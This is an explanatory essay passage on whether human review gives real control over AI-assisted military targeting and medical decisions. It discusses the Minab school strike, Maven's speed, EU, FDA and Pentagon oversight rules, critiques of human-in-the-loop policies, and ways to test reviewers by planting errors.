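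The published official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, that this failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The attacker is legally responsible for verifying a target, whatever software it uses.

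In mid-October the Pentagon was still calling its inquiry ongoing, although officials had described it as all but complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, but had not made a final decision on timing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, so the deadline would not start while the inquiry stays open.

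### Speed, volume and precision

Military officials want such tools mainly because they are fast. A force that finds and strikes targets sooner can disable missiles before the enemy fires them. American officials quoted in the CNN story say they can't risk falling behind in case they have to fight China. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for limits on military AI, accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for autonomy, because software can process information at a scale and speed no human team can match.

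Just Security reports that the military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

These tools could also make strikes more precise. Software could compare every proposed target with recent images and lists of schools and hospitals, which a tired analyst might do for only some of them. The function that Palantir added after Minab is a step in that direction. But there is little public evidence about how accurate these tools are. Just Security cites early tests in which human analysts correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Those tests are weak evidence about the version in use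 in 2026, and identifying a tank in a picture is a different task from noticing that a barracks has become a school.

At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

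Just Security raises a similar concern. An officer who has to validate hundreds of recommendations in limited time may have no chance to form an independent view. If she sees only the final recommendation, she can't examine the data and assumptions behind it. Time pressure also makes automation bias worse, because checking other evidence is the first thing a hurried person drops.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Giving each target one hour of one person's attention would take about 42 reviewers on duty at all times. The military could staff that, and planners can review many targets before a war begins. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against using all the time that software saves to strike more targets and none of it to check them.

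### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

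These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as some systems in policing and the courts, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

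Article 14 sets no minimum time for review and no test of whether overseers catch errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since flawed advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from a face or other body data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though both may be comparing the same blurred photograph.

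In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. A 2016 law exempts decision support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

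The FDA explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The agency does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, reasoning that a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. The 2022 version gave a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Under the 2026 version, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Requiring several options might not have protected patients, since the radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 followed wrong advice most often.

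The fourth condition comes close to defining control, but it concerns what the software allows doctors to do rather than whether they do it. A company can meet it by displaying the software's sources and reasons, even if hardly anyone reads them. Doctors who do read them can still be misled, as some were when they mistook CORA's loosely related sources for proof.

The main American rule for weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Because the directive is department policy, the department can change it without Congress. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that federal law does not clearly prevent AI-enabled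 weapons from selecting and killing a human target without real human control.

Whether the directive covers advisory tools depends on their connection to a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to an operator, who then selects among them. Planning software that recommends a list of buildings is not itself a weapon, and the directive does not clearly cover it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal to extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", which suggests that the current directive leaves out much advisory software.

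Senators have introduced several bills of their own. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that a system's error rate is no higher than trained human operators'. Adam Schiff's would require tests of how people and machines work together in settings with realistic numbers of civilians. Just Security notes that nearly every bill requires some form of human control, but none fully defines it. In mid-October Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill.

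### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expect of human overseers with research on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly can't perform the role. The policies still let an agency answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, so the agency can adopt a system it could not have justified without the oversight.

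Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and show experimentally that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

The bail judges and lung pathologists described earlier are good evidence for Green, since most of the judges did worse than the algorithm they could overrule, and the pathologists corrected only a minority of the model's mistakes. But people did improve on the machine in other cases, such as the experiment on classifying birds. Taken together, the trials support testing each arrangement, as Green proposes, more than they support a general belief that oversight fails.

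A different reply is that people in these roles do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other purposes in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), including giving reasons to the person affected, treating that person with dignity, slowing a process down and providing someone who can be held to account. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to explain a decision to stop treatment even if the doctor does not make the decision more accurate. *Humans in the Loop* also argues that lawmakers should specify the purpose, because someone who is there to be accountable needs different powers from someone who is there to catch mistakes. These other purposes answer part of Green's case, but slowing a strike down or explaining it afterwards does not help the people in a wrongly chosen building unless somebody also finds the error.

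In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if he had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots mishandled the aircraft. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the fact that years of flying with automation had given them little practice for that situation.

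Blame can fall on managers instead of the operator, or responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody is held accountable. A Swiss court convicted managers of the air traffic control company over the Überlingen collision. After Flight 655, the American defence secretary rejected a proposal to censure one of the ship's officers, and the Navy punished nobody. No senior official has publicly accepted responsibility for Minab. Under the law of war, commanders and states remain responsible whatever tools they use, but an outsider can't apply that rule without knowing who approved what, and on what information.

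An operator can also be at fault. An analyst who has time to read a ship's manifest but asks a chatbot instead has made a poor choice, even if his superiors encouraged it. A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have known and changed. The maker is responsible for faults in the software and misleading claims about it, the organisation for data, staffing and deadlines, and the operator for checks she had the time and means to make.

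Fear of blame can weaken a person's control over a decision. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in written scenarios where a patient was harmed. They judged a doctor more favourably if she had accepted an AI system's advice to give standard treatment than if she had rejected it. Rejecting advice to give non-standard treatment brought no similar benefit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow advice to give standard treatment even when it doesn't suit an unusual patient. The study didn't involve real trials, but the incentive resembles that of the judges who, just before an election, more often followed recommendations to detain.

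### Testing for control

Human approval amounts to control only if reviewers have enough time to find errors. An organisation can test this by measuring how long a competent person needs to find a typical error and comparing that with how long reviewers spend. If the check takes 20 minutes and reviewers approve a target every two minutes, they can't be doing the check. Some decisions, such as the Patriot crew's, allow a minute at most. In those cases, people exercise useful control earlier, when they set the criteria, choose the system's operating mode and make sure the radio works.

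Reviewers also need independent evidence that did not pass through the same system and would look different if the recommendation were wrong. A recent photograph would have provided this at Minab, and the manifest itself might have provided it for the Chinese ship. An auditor can take a sample of approvals and trace every piece of evidence to its origin, counting documents that come from the same database entry as one source.

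The third condition is authority to refuse. A reviewer needs the power to stop the action without permission from the person who wants it, and an acceptable alternative such as waiting or asking for another image. Written authority isn't enough if refusals damage careers. Stanislav Petrov later said that the army reprimanded him after the 1983 false alarm for an incomplete log. An auditor can look at what happened to people who refused, especially those whose refusals were reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

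Finally, the organisation needs a record of refusals, with the reason for each and, where possible, what turned out to be true. A complete lack of refusals can be a sign that reviewers are missing errors. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves 200 in a row has almost certainly approved a bad one, because the chance that all 200 are correct is under 2%. A high refusal rate is much weaker evidence about the quality of review, since the second officer in the opening example refused 50 targets without improving the list.

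The organisation can tell the two officers apart by planting errors. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. A military staff could mix outdated or false targets into exercises, and a hospital could do the same with simulated patients, with a safeguard so that nobody acts on them. If reviewers reject 45 of 60 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 63% and 84%. The organisation must also record how many good recommendations they reject and give them the same deadlines and information as in real work, because a reviewer who has an hour in an exercise may catch errors they would miss with 90 seconds in a war.

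If reviewers rarely catch the planted errors, the organisation can give them more time and better evidence, then test them again. Until the reviewers improve, the organisation should require the software to be as reliable as it would need to be if it acted alone, because they are stopping few of its mistakes.
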